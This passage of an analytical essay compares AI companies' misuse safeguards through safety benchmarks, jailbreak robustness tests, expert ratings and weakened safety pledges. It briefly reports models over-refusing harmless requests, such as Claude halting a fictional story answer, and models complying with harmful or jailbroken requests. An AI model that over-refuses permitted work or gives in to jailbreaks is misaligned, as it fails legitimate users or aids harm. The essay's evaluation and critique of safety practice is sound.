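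Small differences in these scores mean little, partly because some of the figures look unreliable. Gemini's HELM score of 0.87 evidently leaves out its zero on the social bias part of the test. Including the zero would lower the score to 0.70. On AIR-Bench, another Stanford test, at least one of the index's figures for Gemini must be wrong, because the overall score of 0.77 is lower than all four of the category scores that make it up.

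Easy tests show little difference between the companies. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested twelve models with undisguised requests for harmful content. Most complied less than 3% of the time, and several never did. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was the outlier at 11.67%, although the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 complied only 0.33% of the time. These two models from one company differ more than most of the companies do from each other, so one model's score is a poor guide to its developer's other models.

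The differences grow when testers use jailbreaks. In August 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI used widely accessible ones to ask models for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that robustness varied substantially between companies and between subjects. Several frontier models fell short of FAR.AI's minimal standard, which requires only reasonable, up-to-date defences against a set list of easily found jailbreaks.

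All these tests measure what a model and its filters do on one access route. They can't measure how soon a company notices a hacking campaign, whether banned users return or whether staff call the police. They also couldn't reveal the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, which was open in late 2025 while Claude was refusing test requests from fictional school shooters.

### Ratings that mostly measure documents

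The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to judge nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of a possible 4.3, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Zhipu and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Only one of the six areas, "Current Harms", is mainly about performance. It includes the Stanford and Center for AI Safety tests and a record of major incidents, but also watermarking, privacy and military contracts. The experts could weight these as they liked. The other areas cover matters such as risk assessment, whistleblowing policies and plans for controlling future AI. One indicator is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which does not affect its ability to detect fraud. On Current Harms,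 Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F.

Even the incident record depends on what companies disclose. The main misuse case listed for Anthropic is the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which the public knows about because Anthropic reported it. Reporting a case can earn credit, since the experts also judge how a company responded. But if a company had kept a similar campaign secret, it would not have been listed. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, ten weeks before Anthropic revealed the gap in its biological filters, so the grades don't reflect that failure. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume they are truthful.

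Changes between editions also need careful interpretation. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by just 0.03 from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65. Much of that fall must have come from areas other than Current Harms, where xAI already had an F in December 2025, before the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. xAI also failed, for the first time, to return the institute's survey.

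SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks, which explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. These scores are for the 2025 versions of the frameworks. The leading companies have since updated theirs, and SaferAI revised its ratings in July 2026.

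For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied at 40%. Companies lost marks mostly for vagueness. They listed filters and monitoring without saying which they would use at which level of danger, and none showed that its measures would be good enough. Stelling and colleagues warn that the scores will be too low for a company with strong safeguards but thin documents, and too high for one that ignores the good promises it writes. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind.

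### What became of the promises

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to publish such frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks, including misuse, below limits they would set themselves. When SaferAI did its assessment, twelve signatories had published a framework and six had not. Those six included Mistral and Zhipu, which still had none in the summer of 2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed.

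Companies have done worse at standing by their promises to hold back. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the companies did this before governments had put a lasting alternative in place.

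Narrower promises about misuse are more useful for comparing the companies, because outsiders can check some of them. Anthropic makes checking easiest because it keeps a dated log of changes to its roadmap. It planned to have world-class internal testing of its safeguards by January 1, 2027, and declared the goal complete in October 2026, after its automated attacker had outperformed the bug bounties. It finished an internal report on data retention on March 29, 2026, and had promised to announce within six weeks whether it would set a new public goal on the subject. On May 5 it announced that it wouldn't, saying that it had a major project under way and didn't think a dated goal would help. This kept the promise but left outsiders with no deadline to judge the project by. A third goal is to have, by January 1, 2027, a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human help, at first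 only cyberattacks on some of its products.

Anthropic sets these goals itself and decides whether it has met them. In February 2026, it wrote in its roadmap that its most powerful models were protected by safeguards at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, with access controls for trusted users exempt from them. This was wrong at the time, because the contractor platforms had neither the safeguards nor the access controls. Anthropic didn't yet know this, but the roadmap's log still doesn't mention the gap.

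Google DeepMind rewrote its framework during SaferAI's assessment. In the earlier version, the company said its monitoring after release would draw on incidents of misuse, continued testing and statistics about its own investigations. In the later one, it refers only to "post-market monitoring". The company had also said it would update its safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough to release. It now says it may do so if it thinks this necessary. The company may still do everything it used to do, but outsiders can no longer tell whether it has broken a commitment.

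xAI went further. Its February 2025 draft promised outside testing of its safeguards and immediate notice to law enforcement in some cases. By August, the outside testing had gone and the company said that it "may" notify the police. It had also removed specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and xAI had released it without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. A company can have good reasons to change a limit, but changing it a month after exceeding it, without explanation, looks bad.

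OpenAI's record is mixed. An early version of its framework included a team to look for kinds of risk that nobody had listed, but the version SaferAI assessed did not. The company did apply its promised biological safeguards when it decided in 2025 that ChatGPT agent might be dangerous. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, judged that OpenAI and "especially" Anthropic had published decent evidence that their biological safeguards were fairly robust. He found almost no information about Google DeepMind's safeguards, and he called xAI's claims dubious, partly because Grok didn't refuse direct questions about making the nerve agent sarin.

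Meta published its framework as promised, but the version SaferAI assessed committed the company to stress-testing safeguards only for models it didn't plan to release. Meta later went beyond this commitment by hiring outside firms to test whether its Muse Spark model resisted harmful requests and jailbreaks. The institute's reviewers still complained that Meta does not disclose its limits, so outsiders can't check whether a model has exceeded one.

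### Explanations for weak safeguards

One reason to keep filters loose is that strict ones drive customers away. There is good evidence that users object to them. A business grew up around sending scientists' blocked questions to other companies' models, and Anthropic had to narrow the biology filter on Fable 5. A reader of Stein-Perlman's article described Claude stopping mid-sentence when asked how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets, apparently because the answer mentioned "biological monitoring".

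The test results suggest that, at least for straightforward requests, a model can refuse harmful ones without over-blocking harmless ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and 0.94 on XSTest, which penalises them for refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zhipu's model had the highest AIR-Bench score, 0.94, but scored only 0.46 on XSTest. In dual-use fields like virology, it is much harder to block harmful requests without also blocking legitimate ones.

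The cost of running filters is a weaker explanation. A filter uses computing power on every request, so a company has some reason to leave it off a cheap model. But Anthropic justified the lighter protection on its older models by saying they were less capable, and the gap on its contractor platforms was an accident.

Launch deadlines probably matter more, although most of the evidence is circumstantial. xAI released Grok's image editing to everyone on X without a separate risk assessment. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use. Anthropic released Fable 5 before its biology filter was ready, but made the filter too strict instead of too loose, so a company in a hurry can still choose whether its legitimate users or the public bear the consequences.

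A lack of safety staff clearly contributed to xAI's failures. Grok's safety team was reportedly tiny in 2025, and the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful one in 2026. Staffing explains much less about OpenAI's decision on the Tumbler Ridge account, because trained staff had read and debated the account.

Competition is the explanation the companies themselves have put in writing. By August 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allowed weaker safeguards if rivals didn't adopt comparable ones. OpenAI set the strictest conditions. It would have to announce the change, show that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind argued that its measures would protect society only if every relevant company took similar ones.

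That argument is strong for the most dangerous abilities, because one company's filter prevents little harm if anyone can get the same help with a weapon elsewhere. The argument is much weaker for misuse such as sexualised images, where a victim is better off each time a tool refuses. Competitive pressure also didn't stop Grok's rivals from refusing the requests that Reuters tried.

Anthropic has also defended its rewritten pledges by saying that it was keeping what had worked in its policy, improving the rest and making its decisions more transparent. Supporters of the change argue that a binding promise in a fast-moving field can commit a company to the wrong measures. That is a fair objection to a detailed technical promise, but a weaker one to a promise not to release a model without adequate protection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, says companies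 now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". He overstates the change, since the documents allow weaker safeguards under certain conditions but contain no plan to use them. Stelling and colleagues do credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind didn't do for their changes.

The law may now give companies another reason to promise less. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company that writes "may" instead of "will" reduces its legal risk. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and other rules, and describes its older policy as voluntary. The new framework covers hacking, which isn't one of the older policy's current thresholds. Legislators could remove the incentive to be vague by setting minimum commitments that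 a framework must include.
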